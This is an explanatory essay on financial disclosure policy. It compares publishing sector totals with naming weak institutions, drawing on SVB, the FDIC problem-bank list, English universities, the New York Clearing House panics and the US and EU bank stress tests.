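SVB's parent company, SVB Financial Group, published its 2022 annual report in February 2023. Under US accounting rules, a bank that intends and is able to hold a bond until repayment can record it at roughly what it paid. A fall in the bond's market value then does not reduce the bank's reported capital. The table compares the losses on such bonds with shareholders' equity (the owners' capital in the accounts) at the end of 2022, in billions of dollars.

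| | All insured institutions | SVB Financial Group |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | 23,600 | about 212 |
| Equity | 2,207 | about 16 |
| Unrealised losses on bonds held to maturity | 341 | about 15 |
| Losses as a share of equity | 15% | over 90% |

Although the industry as a whole could have absorbed these losses several times over, SVB could barely have absorbed its own. It had less than 1% of the industry's assets but more than 4% of the losses.

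The industry total hid that difference, but SVB published both numbers in its accounts, where investors, journalists and the bank's larger customers could have found them and divided one by the other. Outsiders who did not look closely enough therefore share some of the blame, and it would be unfair to call this simple concealment.

SVB's regulatory capital ratios also left out the losses on these bonds, which were its main problem. The FDIC published a count of weak banks alongside the averages, but it based the count on these ratios. It found that 11 institutions did not meet the requirements for the "well-capitalized" category, and SVB was not one of them.

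On 8 March SVB announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise new capital. Most of its deposits were above the insured limit of $250,000, so its customers had good reason to leave quickly. They withdrew $42 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March. The Federal Reserve, which supervised SVB, concluded in a review the following month that its supervisors had identified weaknesses at the bank but had not done enough to make it fix them.

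#### The problem-bank list

The FDIC's problem-bank list consists of banks that supervisors rate 4 or 5 on a scale of 1 to 5, with 5 the worst, according to BNN Bloomberg's *FDIC says problem bank list grew by 8 lenders last quarter*. Each bank on the list receives its own plan for correcting its problems. The FDIC publishes the number of banks on the list and their total assets but not their names, so the public can't use it to identify a bank in trouble.

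At the end of 2022 the FDIC's problem bank list had 39 banks, the fewest in the history of the agency's quarterly reports, with total assets of $47.5 billion. SVB alone had more than $200 billion, so the published total showed that SVB was not on the list, even though the names were secret.

So naming the banks on the official list would not have warned SVB's depositors. Calculated Risk's *Q4 2022 Update Unofficial Problem Bank* (2023), a list kept by outsiders that does name banks, lists 49 institutions with total assets of $51.1 billion at the end of 2022. SVB was too large to have been on that list either. The official list records the judgement of supervisors, and they had not rated SVB as a problem bank, so aggregation did not hide its failure.

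During 2021 the number of problem banks fell from 56 to 44, but their assets rose from $56 billion to $170 billion. In the last quarter of 2022 the number fell by 3 and the assets by $116.3 billion. Most likely, at least one very large bank joined the list and later left it. A reader who knew which large banks were in difficulty could have made a reasonable guess at the name, so publishing only a total gives limited protection to the identity of a bank much larger than the others on the list.

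The count has also been a weak guide to the danger of a major failure, since a small bank and a very large one each add one to it. The Daily Hodl's *US Banks Report $306,100,000 in Unrealized Losses* (2026) reported from FDIC data that the count had risen to 60 by the end of 2025. By the third quarter of 2026 it was back at 39, the same number as just before SVB failed.

### English universities in 2026

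The Office for Students (OfS), which regulates higher education in England, published its main report on the sector's finances for 2026 in May. *Financial sustainability of higher education providers in England* (2026) covers 279 universities and other institutions. The sector's income grew by 2.7% in 2024–25, and its surplus, adjusted for pension changes and some other items, grew by 14.7%, but 35.8% of institutions ran a deficit.

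The OfS cautioned that improvements in the aggregate "mask substantial variation". Gains at medium-sized, smaller and specialist institutions more than offset a decline at larger universities. *The financial state of the sector in England for 2026*, an article in Wonkhe, a British publication on higher education policy, concluded that whole-sector trends were therefore of little use.

Dividing the sector into groups only partly revealed which institutions were struggling. Medium-sized and smaller institutions improved as groups, but nearly half in each did worse than the year before. Larger research universities declined as a group, yet nearly half of them did better. A student who knew a university's group would have learned little about whether its finances were improving or worsening.

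The outlook had worsened by 3 December 2026, when the OfS published an update after fewer international students than expected had enrolled. According to Nairametrics' *UK universities face £1.4 billion income shortfall as international student numbers drop* (2026), 237 institutions sent the regulator new figures in November. They expected £1.4 billion less income in 2026–27 than they had previously forecast, and their expected surplus had fallen from £900 million to £400 million.

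The estimates of how many institutions are in deficit come from different sources and cover different years.

| Year | Basis | Institutions in deficit |
|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | Audited results | 35.8% |
| 2025–26 | OfS estimate if institutions take no corrective action | 119 (42.7%) |
| 2026–27 | Earlier projection | 86 |
| 2026–27 | OfS estimate in December 2026 | 136 (49%) |

The estimate for 2025–26 comes from *Financial pressures and financial sustainability*, a page on the website of the regulator, the Office for Students. Among the 237 institutions that sent new figures, the number expecting a deficit in 2026–27 rose from 77 to 102.

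Those 237 institutions therefore expect a combined surplus of £400 million even though 102 of them expect to lose money. Neither figure shows how much the 102 will lose in total, which would be a better measure of the danger to students than the net surplus is.

The fall in international recruitment is just as uneven. International students need a confirmation of acceptance from their university to apply for a visa. Wonkhe's *OfS sees risks to sector financial stability* (2026) reported that the number issued to postgraduates had dropped by 18.9% across the sector and by 37.2% at larger teaching universities. Those universities had forecast a 0.2% rise in international postgraduate recruitment. Larger research universities issued 6.7% more confirmations to undergraduates than the year before.

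#### What the regulator withholds

A deficit in one year does not mean a university is failing, since it may have reserves or be paying for a reorganisation. The OfS therefore judges financial risk separately, placing each institution in one of five categories. LBC's *Universities face £1.4bn cash crisis as income from international student recruitment falls* reported that 58 institutions are in category 3, for "actual financial concerns", and 15 are in category 4, for "acute" ones. Category 5 is for institutions leaving the market.

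The OfS knows which 73 institutions are in categories 3 and 4 but does not name them. It can require an institution to send financial information more often. Applicants can look up a university's past results in the end-of-year accounts data that the sector's statistics agency publishes, but they can't see its forecasts, as Wonkhe pointed out, or its risk category. This gap matters to someone choosing a three-year course, who needs to know whether the university will still be open at the end of it.

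In its May report the OfS said it looks at patterns across the sector and groups of similar institutions "rather than drawing conclusions about any individual provider's financial position". This describes the report's scope but does not justify withholding the names. In December it stressed that it does not assume an institution will become insolvent or close, even if its rating is "acute". That is a reason to interpret the ratings cautiously, and it suggests why publishing them with names could mislead people.

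Howling, a lawyer outside the regulator, warned in *What do the OfS' new risk categories really tell us* in September 2026 that banks might write the categories into their loan agreements. If a university entered category 4, its lender could demand early repayment just as the OfS paused the university's funding, and the two together could make it insolvent. The danger exists even if the category stays confidential, as long as the lender can find it out. The OfS also keeps its thresholds for each financial measure secret, so outsiders can't reliably work out a university's category from its accounts.

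Publishing forecasts for named institutions would still leave a problem, because universities write the forecasts themselves and the OfS has repeatedly found them too optimistic. In May it modelled what would happen if student recruitment did not grow after 2025–26, and found that 163 institutions (58.4%) would be in deficit by 2028–29 unless they took action. In the most severe of its three scenarios, 196 would be. The OfS results do not identify individual institutions, as European bank stress tests do.

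Universities' forecasts implied about 76,000 additional full-time undergraduates from the UK by 2028–29. The OfS calculated that growth in the number of 18-year-olds would supply about 39,000 if the same proportion of them went to university. A single university can plausibly expect to grow faster than the population by attracting students from its competitors, so its forecast may look reasonable on its own. The OfS had to add the forecasts together to see that they were unlikely to all come true.

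## Why would anyone publish only the total?

The Office for Students has some reason to fear that naming a weak university would weaken it further. The danger is greater for banks. A bank lends out most of the money that its depositors can withdraw on demand, so even a sound bank can't repay everyone at once. If depositors read that their bank is the weakest in the city, they hurry to withdraw. The bank then has to sell its loans and bonds quickly at low prices, which can make it insolvent. Depositors at the next weakest bank, which they can identify from the published ratios, then have reason to withdraw too.

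New York's bankers acted on this reasoning for decades before the United States had a central bank. *How Did Pre-Fed Banking Panics End?* (Gorton and Tallman, 2016) reconstructs what they did from newspapers and the bankers' own minutes.

### The New York Clearing House

New York banks founded the Clearing House Association in 1854 to settle each other's cheques in one place every day. A bank that accepted a cheque drawn on another member took the risk that the other bank couldn't pay, so the association examined its members and could expel them. It kept the results private, but each member had to publish a weekly summary of its loans, deposits and cash, so in ordinary times depositors could compare one bank with another.

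The association stopped publishing the individual figures in five panics between 1873 and 1907. In the three most severe, the banks also restricted cash withdrawals, which is known as suspending convertibility. Gorton and Tallman give the following dates for these steps, though some are approximate because the association never announced a suspension or its end.

| Step | 1873 | 1893 | 1907 |
|---|---|---|---|
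| Individual figures stop | 20 September | 17 June | 26 October |
| First loan certificates | 20 September | 21 June | 26 October |
| Banks restrict cash withdrawals | 22 September | 3 August | 26 October |
| Premium on cash appears | 25 September | 5 August | 31 October |
| Premium reaches zero | 23 October | 2 September | 28 December |
| Cash payments resume | 1 November | 2 September | 1 January 1908 |
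| Individual figures return | 6 December | 4 November | 8 February 1908 |
| Last loan certificates cancelled | 14 January 1874 | 1 November | 28 March 1908 |

Banks could pay one another with loan certificates instead of cash, which left more cash available for depositors. To get certificates, a member bank handed over bonds or commercial loans as security. It received certificates for at most 75% of the security's market value and paid 6% or 7% annual interest on them.

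The members guaranteed the certificates jointly. Suppose a bank pledged bonds worth $100,000 for certificates of $75,000 and then failed, and the bonds sold for only $60,000. If the bank had nothing else to pay with, the surviving members would share the $15,000 loss in proportion to their capital. The association suspended one member, Chemical National, for three months because it refused to accept certificates.

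#### Secret borrowing and brief verdicts

Newspapers could report the total number of certificates the association had issued, but the association kept each bank's borrowing secret because a known borrower would have looked weak. In 1890 some of the larger banks had an informal understanding that they would apply for certificates they didn't need, so that applying would not be seen as a sign of weakness. In *Liquidity Creation without a Lender of Last Resort*, Tallman and Moen (2010) used records of individual loans to show that in 1907 the six largest banks took more than 70% of the certificates issued to member national banks, apparently more than they needed for themselves. Knowing that a bank had borrowed that year would therefore have revealed little about its strength.

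When rumours spread about a particular bank, the association sometimes sent examiners and published their verdict without the details. On 17 October 1907, for example, its examiners arrived at the Mercantile National Bank after the close of business, and at midnight the association's chairman announced that the bank was perfectly solvent. The association then arranged loans for the bank and demanded that all its directors resign. In May 1893, by contrast, the association examined the National Bank of Deposit, which was not a member, and publicly recommended that the bank close.

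But a short verdict could mislead. In November 1881, when there was no panic, the association certified to the press that Tradesmen's National Bank was "entirely sound". Depositors saw only this certificate. The committee's minutes from five days later record that it had found many weak assets and large loans to the bank's own officers, and had warned them that disaster was certain unless they changed how they ran the bank.

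#### A price for the whole system

During a suspension people could still pay by cheque. A bank certified the cheque and stamped it "Payable through the Clearing House". Other members of the clearing house would then accept it but didn't have to exchange it for cash. Anyone who needed cash could buy it from a broker with certified cheques, at a premium. When the premium was 5%, roughly its peak in these panics, $1.00 in cash cost $1.05 in certified cheques.

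Gorton and Tallman interpret the premium as a public measure of the risk that the clearing house as a whole would fail. The measure was imperfect, because a shortage of cash also raised it. But it let depositors follow the condition of the banks as a group when they had no figures for comparing individual banks.

The premium had disappeared or almost disappeared by the time the banks resumed cash payments. Individual banks' figures reappeared about five weeks after resumption in 1873 and 1908, and nine weeks after it in 1893. The public went without them for 11 weeks in 1873, 20 in 1893 and 15 in 1907–08.

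### Why this total was informative

The main total the association published was the reserve surplus, which was the members' combined cash reserves minus the 25% of deposits they were supposed to hold. In November 1907 it was a deficit of $54 million, which the association published while concealing which banks were responsible. The deficit had shrunk to $12 million when the banks resumed payments in January, and Gorton and Tallman conclude that depositors needed to see the figure improving but did not need it to be above zero yet.

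In 1873 the association withheld even the total, publishing no combined figures between 20 September and late November. By then the premium on cash had been zero for about a month, so the total can't have ended that panic, although the premium and the association's announcements may have helped.

Combining strong and weak banks in one total made more sense here than in most sectors, because the clearing house had partly bound its members to support one another. In 1873 they agreed to pool their cash and let a committee move it from bank to bank, so the total showed the cash available to support each of them.

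The members did not pool their reserves in 1893 or 1907, and their joint guarantee covered the loan certificates but not deposits, so a depositor still had a claim on only one bank. The guarantee helped depositors indirectly, because a weak bank could borrow on the credit of the whole group, and the other members would share the loss if it failed while in debt to them. But withdrawals hit some banks harder than others. According to a history of the panics published in 1910, the few large banks that held most of the country's interbank deposits must have lost far more of their reserves in 1893 than a reader would infer from the total. The 1893 total was less informative than the 1873 total would have been, had the association published it.

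#### How many banks failed?

Gorton and Tallman compared lists of members from before and after each panic. All 64 members survived the panic of 1893. Of the 53 members in 1907, four disappeared from the list. Gorton and Tallman count two of those four as failures, one of which reopened under another name. They report no failures in 1873, but they also record that a member, the National Bank of the Commonwealth, failed that September with no loss to its creditors.

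The losses were also small. The association's president said in 1908 that it had issued $260 million in loan certificates on nine occasions without losing a dollar. Later, when a conservator took charge of one member, Time magazine reported that no member had failed to pay its depositors in full for at least 50 years.

It is hard to say how much secrecy contributed to this record. The association admitted only banks that passed its examination, and it lent only against good security. Restricting withdrawals also slows a run directly, whatever depositors believe. The premium also attracted gold from abroad, because an importer could exchange gold for a larger sum in certified cheques. Nearly $98 million had arrived by 4 January 1908, which would have eased the shortage of cash even if every bank had continued to publish its accounts.

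Names did come out in two milder panics. In 1884 the public knew that the Metropolitan National Bank was in trouble. Its deposits fell from $7.4 million to $1.2 million in five weeks, and it closed for good that November. Its losses support the bankers' fear of identifying weak banks, but the run did not spread, apparently because the association lent the Metropolitan enough to pay the depositors who left. In 1890 the *New York Times* named banks that had borrowed certificates, and the panic still ended without a suspension.

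The arrangement also protected only members. In October 1907 the association refused to help the Knickerbocker Trust, a large deposit-taking company that was not a member, and the trust closed. Runs on other trust companies continued into November.

Despite the association's secrecy, its committee knew, or could find out, which members were weak. It also had money and a strong motive to act, because its own banks would bear the losses. No one was in that position during the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s.

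#### When the statements ended

The clearing house stopped issuing its weekly statements years after the last of these panics. Time's *Business* reported that it had issued them for nearly 75 years since its founding, which puts the change at about 1928. The clearing house said that reports from the Federal Reserve, the central bank Congress created in 1913, had made the statements unnecessary. Many on Wall Street suspected that the banks wanted to hide that their reserves were too low.

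The motive is only suspected, but the association no longer had its old justification for withholding the figures. There was no panic to calm, and the members weren't guaranteeing each other's emergency debts, so secrecy deprived depositors of information without benefiting them.

### A test with a comparison group

The Great Depression allows a comparison that the New York panics do not, between banks that kept their accounts secret and similar banks that did not. In March 1933 the federal government closed every bank in the country for four days and promised to let only solvent ones reopen. Afterwards, New York State's regulator stopped publishing balance sheets for the banks it had chartered, and did not resume until 1935. Nationally chartered banks, often in the same towns, soon had to publish theirs again in local newspapers.

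Anderson and Copeland (2020), in *Information Management in Times of Crisis*, compared deposits at the two kinds of bank. Their sample had 661 banks by June 1933 and excluded those in New York City, Albany and Buffalo, which had different customers. They filled in missing balance sheets from a directory that bankers bought to check on one another and that ordinary depositors rarely saw.

Both kinds of bank were losing deposits, but in 1933 those with secret accounts lost fewer, and their deposits ended up about 4% higher than if they had followed the trend at national banks. In 1934 the difference was no longer statistically significant, although the accounts were still secret. Federal deposit insurance had begun that January, and insured depositors have little reason to study a balance sheet. Anderson and Copeland also ran the comparison in New Jersey, where the state regulator had not suspended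 publication, and found no difference in either year. Another 1933 reform is therefore less likely to explain the result.

The study is the best evidence that secrecy can slow withdrawals, but the effect was modest. Some depositors may also have moved their money from a national bank to a nearby state bank, in which case the measured difference would overstate the benefit of secrecy to the banking system as a whole. The secrecy also followed an assurance that the government had kept insolvent banks closed, so the result is weak evidence about a regulator that hides individual accounts without first dealing with the worst banks. And if insurance removed the benefit, the case for secrecy today rests mainly on money above the insured limit, which was about 40% of US deposits in mid-2019.

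### Anonymous lending in 2008

When the financial crisis of 2007–2008 began, the Federal Reserve already offered emergency loans through its discount window. Banks were reluctant to use it because they feared that others would discover their borrowing and take it as a sign of weakness. The Federal Reserve therefore set up new programmes that kept borrowers' names secret, including the Term Auction Facility, which auctioned loans to banks. Gorton and Tallman compare these loans to the clearing house's certificates. They think a temporary ban on betting against the shares of 797 financial firms had a similar purpose, since a collapsing share price can also suggest that a bank is weak.

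In 2008 public money stood behind the banks, rather than guarantees from other banks, so taxpayers had an interest in the borrowers' names that outsiders did not have in 1907. Congress therefore required the Federal Reserve in 2010 to name the borrowers from its crisis programmes, which it did that December, and to identify later users of the discount window after about two years. As in the earlier panics, the public received the individual figures once they could no longer start a run.

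Gorton and Tallman judge that the government's response averted another depression. But that response also included bailouts, near-zero interest rates and a stress test with published results showing how much capital each large bank had to raise. The outcome alone doesn't show how much the anonymity contributed.

### When silence helps and when it backfires

The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1971 that information can destroy insurance. Homeowners can agree to share the cost of fires as long as nobody knows whose house will burn. Once they know, the owners of the safe houses have no reason to join. Similarly, strong banks may agree to guarantee the others while nobody knows which banks are weak, but refuse once someone publishes a list of the weak ones.

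Dang, Gorton, Holmström and Ordoñez made a related argument about deposits in *Banks as Secret Keepers* (2017). A bank deposit works as money because everyone accepts a dollar of it as a dollar, without investigating the bank. Before the Civil War, Americans paid each other with notes issued by individual banks, and newspapers printed how far below face value each bank's notes traded. The discounts gave useful information about the banks, but they also led to disputes over what a note was worth.

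Whether withholding individual results keeps banks open depends on how many of the banks are sound. Suppose each bank needs to raise 1 from investors, who will provide it only if they expect the bank to be worth at least 1. Sound banks are worth 1.3 and unsound ones 0.8, and investors can't tell them apart unless a regulator publishes each bank's results.

| Share of good banks | Average value | Funded if the regulator is silent | Funded if it publishes every result |
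|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.10 | All | The good 60% |
| 30% | 0.95 | None | The good 30% |

If the regulator doesn't reveal which banks are good, every bank stays open as long as at least 40% of them are. Below that share, investors won't fund any of them, and the good banks can survive only if the regulator identifies them. Publishing only the total can therefore be the right policy in a mild crisis, but in a severe one it can cause good banks to fail along with the bad.

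Even when 60% of banks are good, not identifying the bad ones has a cost, because each bad bank takes in 1 and is worth only 0.8. Keeping a bad bank open benefits society only if closing it would cost other people more than 0.2, for example because its borrowers would lose their credit or depositors elsewhere would panic.

Goldstein and Leitner, in *Stress Tests and Information Disclosure* (2018), found that in such cases a regulator can do better by revealing some information than by revealing everything or nothing. If three of ten banks are good, the regulator could publish a list of seven that passed, made up of the three good banks and four bad ones. Those seven are worth 1.01 on average, so investors would fund them all, whereas under full disclosure they would fund only the three good ones. But investors have to trust the regulator not to add more bad banks to the list. A fifth would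 lower the average to 0.99, and if investors found out, they would fund none of the eight.

The average is also reliable only for people who spread their money. An investor with a stake in all seven banks gets fair value, but a depositor with all their savings in one has a four in seven chance of having picked a bad bank. Deposit insurance covers small savers against that risk, but patients and students have no equivalent protection.

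The number of bad banks is also fixed in the example. In practice, managers have less to fear from running a weak bank if they expect regulators to keep quiet about it, so more banks may become weak. Insolvent savings and loan associations used the time they gained in the 1980s to grow and take bigger risks. Silence is safer if the regulator keeps it brief and acts on what it knows.

### Anonymity in exchange for candour

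Another argument for withholding names is that people inside an institution often see dangers that outsiders cannot, and they may report them only if nobody can use the reports against them.

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates US aviation, began collecting reports of such near misses. Pilots were wary of confessing to an agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports in 1976.

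NASA still runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System, and the FAA pays for it. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics send in accounts of unsafe events. NASA's analysts remove names and other details that might identify people or companies before adding a report to a public database. They also warn of urgent hazards. The FAA generally waives fines and suspensions for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, but the waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

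NASA has received well over a million reports, many of them about mistakes that no one outside the cockpit would otherwise have known about. This suggests that the bargain works, but it is unclear whether pilots report mainly because NASA conceals their names or because the FAA waives the penalty. If the waiver is the main reason, a regulator could publish the airline's name and still receive the same reports, unless that name would help to identify the pilot.

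Because the reports are voluntary, they also can't show how common a danger is. A rise in their number may mean that flying has become more dangerous or that crews have become more willing to report. For the same reason, publishing the number of reports for each airline could punish the one whose crews are most honest. A passenger can't use the database to choose a safe airline. But airlines must separately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of accidents, and the board publishes its findings under the airline's name, so the anonymous reports supplement the named record.

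## What happened when supervisors published results bank by bank?

In 2009, during the financial crisis, bank supervisors in the United States and the European Union each estimated how their largest banks would cope if the recession got worse. The US supervisors published the results for each bank by name. The EU supervisors published only combined figures that year, then published results for named banks in 2010. Both faced the New York bankers' old worry that naming a weak bank could start a run on it.

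### How a stress test works

Supervisors first write a severe but plausible scenario for the economy over two or three years, with figures for output, unemployment and property prices. They or the banks then estimate how many borrowers would default and how much value the banks' securities would lose. They add the income each bank would still earn to its capital, subtract its losses, and divide the result by its risk-weighted assets, which usually grow in a recession because loans become riskier.

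Suppose a bank starts with capital of 9 and risk-weighted assets of 100, and the supervisors set a threshold of 6%. The table shows the outcome under two forecasts of its income.

| | Low income forecast | High income forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Capital at the start | 9 | 9 |
| Income | 3 | 6 |
| Losses | 8 | 8 |
| Capital at the end | 4 | 7 |
| Risk-weighted assets at the end | 110 | 110 |
| Capital ratio | 3.6% | 6.4% |
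| Shortfall | 2.6 | 0 |

Both columns show the same bank in the same recession, and the bank passes in the second column only because its projected earnings are higher.

### Two tests in 2009

The Federal Reserve and other US agencies tested 19 banking companies, each with more than $100 billion in assets. In May 2009 they announced that the 19 could lose about $600 billion over two years and that ten of them had to raise a total of $74.6 billion. Bank of America needed $33.9 billion, Wells Fargo $13.7 billion and GMAC, a car lender, $11.5 billion. The other nine did not have to raise anything, and their surpluses did not reduce the total. The ten had six months to find the money, and the Treasury had promised to supply whatever they couldn't raise privately. Only GMAC needed more public money to fill its gap.

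The Committee of European Banking Supervisors (CEBS), a body of national supervisors, coordinated the European test of 22 cross-border groups, which held 60% of the EU's banking assets. In October, CEBS (2009) reported that losses could reach almost €400 billion over two years, but that the groups' aggregate ratio of Tier 1 capital would stay above 8% and no bank's ratio would fall below 6%. The legal minimum was 4%. CEBS said the test was meant to give policymakers aggregate information, not to assess how much capital individual banks needed.

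The statement that no bank would fall below 6% was more useful than the 8% average because, if true, it meant the average concealed no shortfall against a 6% threshold. But outsiders could not check it. National supervisors had run the calculations for their own banks, and CEBS had combined the results without publishing them individually. Investors could not tell which groups came close to 6%, or which owed their position to state support. CEBS itself attributed the sector's resilience "to a large extent" to government capital and guarantees.

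The test also covered only large international groups, and CEBS warned that the results might not apply to other banks.

### Europe names its banks

The next test also included domestic lenders. CEBS's *Aggregate outcome of the 2010 EU wide stress test exercise* (2010), published that July, covers 91 banks from 20 countries. Under the harshest scenario, the banks' aggregate Tier 1 ratio would fall from 10.3% to 9.2% by the end of 2011. Seven banks would drop below the test's threshold of 6%, with a combined shortfall of €3.5 billion. This time the banks and their national supervisors published individual results, which CEBS collected on its website.

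Nobody could have inferred the seven failures from the aggregate ratio of 9.2%. CEBS put government support at €169.6 billion, or about 1.2 percentage points of that ratio, which implies risk-weighted assets of roughly €14 trillion. The 91 banks together therefore had about €450 billion more capital than they needed for a 6% ratio. The combined shortfall at the seven banks that failed equalled less than 0.03 percentage points of the aggregate ratio.

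According to BIS's *EU bank stress tests* (2010), the seven banks that failed were five Spanish savings banks, Hypo Real Estate of Germany and the Agricultural Bank of Greece. The amounts it gives for them add up to €3.2 billion, so at least one is slightly off. Another 20 banks finished between 6% and 7%. If the threshold had been one percentage point higher, CEBS would have reported 27 failures, nearly a third of the sample.

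#### Why so few banks failed

Critics at the time thought the test was too easy, and its details support them. Investors were already worried that some European governments would not repay their debts, and Greece had needed a rescue in May. Yet CEBS applied losses on government bonds only to those that banks held for trading. Banks kept the vast bulk of their government bonds in a separate category, the banking book, where the test left prices unchanged.

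The income forecasts were also generous. The banks' losses in the harshest scenario came to €566 billion, and the BIS noted that their expected operating income almost exactly offset these losses. National supervisors challenged the forecasts, but the test's rules set no specific limit on them. CEBS also did not directly test liquidity, a bank's ability to repay depositors and other lenders who want their money back.

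The ECB (2010), the European Commission and CEBS nevertheless declared jointly that the results confirmed "the overall resilience of the EU banking system".

#### The Irish banks

Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland, the two Irish banks in the test, both passed, with Tier 1 ratios of 6.5% and 7.1% in the harshest scenario. Four months later Ireland agreed to an international rescue of €85 billion, up to €35 billion of it for the banks. The banks had made huge losses on property loans, and depositors and other lenders were withdrawing their money. The state took control of Allied Irish that December. The test had left out Anglo Irish Bank, a nationalised lender with even larger losses.

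In March 2011 Ireland's central bank published a new test of four banks, using an outside firm's estimates of their loan losses. It concluded that the four needed another €24 billion, almost seven times the shortfall that CEBS had found at all 91 banks the previous summer. The two sums aren't fully comparable, because the Irish test used a stricter definition of capital and added a safety buffer, and the economy had worsened in between. But the difference is far too large to call the first result reliable.

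The named results still had some value. They placed Allied Irish half a percentage point above the threshold, which an investor could not have learned from the aggregate. Banks also published their holdings of each EU government's debt, so an investor who thought the test too lenient could apply harsher losses to those holdings and recalculate each bank's capital.

#### A pass before a collapse

The European Banking Authority, which replaced CEBS in 2011, published another test that July, with more than 3,000 figures for each of 90 banks. Eight failed, with a combined shortfall of €2.5 billion. Dexia, a Franco-Belgian lender, passed comfortably but had to be broken up within three months. *Was the ECB's Comprehensive Assessment up to standard?* (De Groen, 2014) cites Dexia as a reason to distrust ratios based on risk-weighted assets. Such ratios treat many government bonds as free of risk,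 and Dexia had large bond holdings.

A stress test can also exclude a bank that later fails or omit the risk that causes the failure. Silicon Valley Bank was due to enter the Federal Reserve's stress test for the first time in 2024, but it failed in 2023. In the main scenarios for 2022 and 2023, interest rates fell during a recession, whereas the bank's losses came from rising rates. Even if the Federal Reserve had tested the bank and published its result by name, depositors would probably have read that it was safe.

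### The 2014 assessment

The European Central Bank took over the supervision of the euro area's largest banks in November 2014. Before doing so, it checked the accounts of 130 banks and then ran a stress test on the corrected figures. Its inspectors reviewed loan files and applied a single definition of a non-performing loan, which is roughly a loan that the borrower has stopped repaying or is unlikely to repay in full. The file review added €81 billion to the banks' non-performing loans and other non-performing assets, and the common definition added the rest of the €136 billion total increase.

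Checking the banks' accounts before publishing the results addressed the problem of misleading accounts, like those that had hidden insolvency in the savings and loan crisis. Naming individual banks does not solve that problem.

The ECB found that 25 of the 130 banks had too little capital, with a total shortfall of about €25 billion. Twelve of them had already raised enough during 2014, and the other 13 still lacked almost €9.5 billion. In the adverse scenario, the median bank's ratio of common equity Tier 1 (CET1) fell from 12.4% to 8.3%, well above the 5.5% threshold. The European Banking Authority ran a parallel test of 123 banks, most of them the same ones, and reported an average of 8.5%. Neither figure shows that almost one bank in five had fallen short.

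| Test | Institutions | Sector figure under stress | Named results? | Institutions short | Total shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, May 2009 | 19 | Losses of about $600 billion | Yes | 10 | $74.6 billion |
| EU, October 2009 | 22 | Tier 1 ratio above 8% | No | None reported | None reported |
| EU, July 2010 | 91 | Tier 1 ratio of 9.2% | Yes | 7 | €3.5 billion |
| Euro area, October 2014 | 130 | Median CET1 ratio of 8.3% | Yes | 25 | About €25 billion |

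The totals don't measure which region's banks were weaker, because the scenarios, thresholds and definitions of capital all differed.

#### Using the names to run a different test

The ECB had published detailed figures for each bank, so de Groen could apply thresholds other than the ECB's. He counted the capital that banks had raised up to September 2014 and estimated how many would still fall short in the adverse scenario.

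| Requirement | Banks short | Total shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| CET1 of 5.5%, the ECB's threshold | 14 | €9.5 billion |
| Tier 1 capital of 6% | 17 | €11 billion |
| Leverage ratio of 3% | 34 | Almost €21 billion |
| Capital and leverage rules due in later years, combined | 47 | €44.5 billion |

His count in the first row is one higher than the ECB's because a small bank in Malta had repaid capital after the ECB's cut-off date.

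The choice of measure also affected where the failing banks were. Those that failed the ECB's test were mainly in southern Europe, nine of them in Italy. On the leverage ratio, which ignores risk weights, the failures included five banks in Germany, four each in Belgium and France, and three in the Netherlands.

De Groen's larger totals come partly from rules that did not yet apply, so they don't prove that the ECB miscounted. But if the ECB had published only a median or a total shortfall, no outsider could have made the calculation. The most useful effect of publishing detailed results for each named bank may be that outsiders can run a stricter test when the official one is lenient.

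### Did investors learn anything?

Economists have tried to answer this question with event studies. They estimate how much a bank's share price would have moved on the day of an announcement based on the market's movement alone. They treat the difference between the actual and estimated movements, called the abnormal return, as the response to the news. If a share that usually moves one and a half times as much as the market gains 4% on a day when the market gains 1%, its expected gain is 1.5% and its abnormal return is 2.5%.

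*The Information Value of the Stress Test* (Morgan, Peristiani and Savino, 2014) applied the method to the US test of 2009. It found that investors had largely worked out beforehand which banks would need capital, but not how much. Banks with larger capital gaps had worse abnormal returns, after adjusting for the gap that investors seemed to expect. Secrecy would therefore have done little to hide which banks were weak in that crisis. Investors learned the size of each bank's gap from the published results, which they could not have learned from a sector average or a list of the banks that failed the test.

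In *Supervisors as Information Producers*, Petrella and Resti (2013) studied the European stress test of 2011. Investors had not anticipated the results, and prices responded both to the new detail about each bank's existing loans and bonds and to how badly the bank fared in the scenario. Investors evidently took the simulation seriously, even though Dexia passed the same test.

De Groen reports a less favourable result from a study he and a colleague made of the pre-2014 European exercises. They too found the announcements informative, but investors didn't distinguish between banks with a shortfall and banks without one. Both findings can be right. Whether a bank passes depends on where supervisors set the threshold, and a bank that barely passes is hardly safer than one that barely fails. Investors with thousands of figures for each bank had little reason to rely on the verdict.

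#### When the average return is zero

An ordinary event study can itself hide what happened to individual banks. If one bank's shares rise 3% on good news and another's fall 3% on bad news, the average abnormal return is zero, and a researcher might conclude that the results contained no news.

In *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests*, Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner (2017) avoided this by ignoring the sign of each return, so the two banks in the example average 3%. For US tests from 2009 to 2015, they found that share prices moved significantly more than usual and trading volume rose when the results came out. The effect seemed stronger for riskier banks and those with more debt. They found no signs that private analysts had stopped doing their own research because the Federal Reserve was doing it for them.

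Two of these authors, like Morgan and his colleagues, worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, so much of the favourable evidence about the central bank's tests comes from its own economists. A more general weakness of the method is that supervisors often release results together with other news. After the European test of 2010, bank shares rose 2% on the first trading day and the cost of insuring banks' debt fell. Both trends continued for weeks, but the BIS could not separate the effect of the test from the effect of new international capital rules announced in the same period.

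### Did naming cause runs?

None of the ten US companies with a shortfall suffered a run after the announcement in May 2009. The seven European banks that failed the 2010 stress test did not set off a wider panic either. But in both cases, governments had offered to cover the shortfalls. Depositors who read that Bank of America was $33.9 billion short also knew that the Treasury would provide the money if investors refused. Some European countries had set up similar funds before the results came out, and others announced that public money was available.

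In September 2010 the BIS noted that the largest banks were finding it easier to borrow, while medium-sized and smaller banks reportedly still had difficulty.

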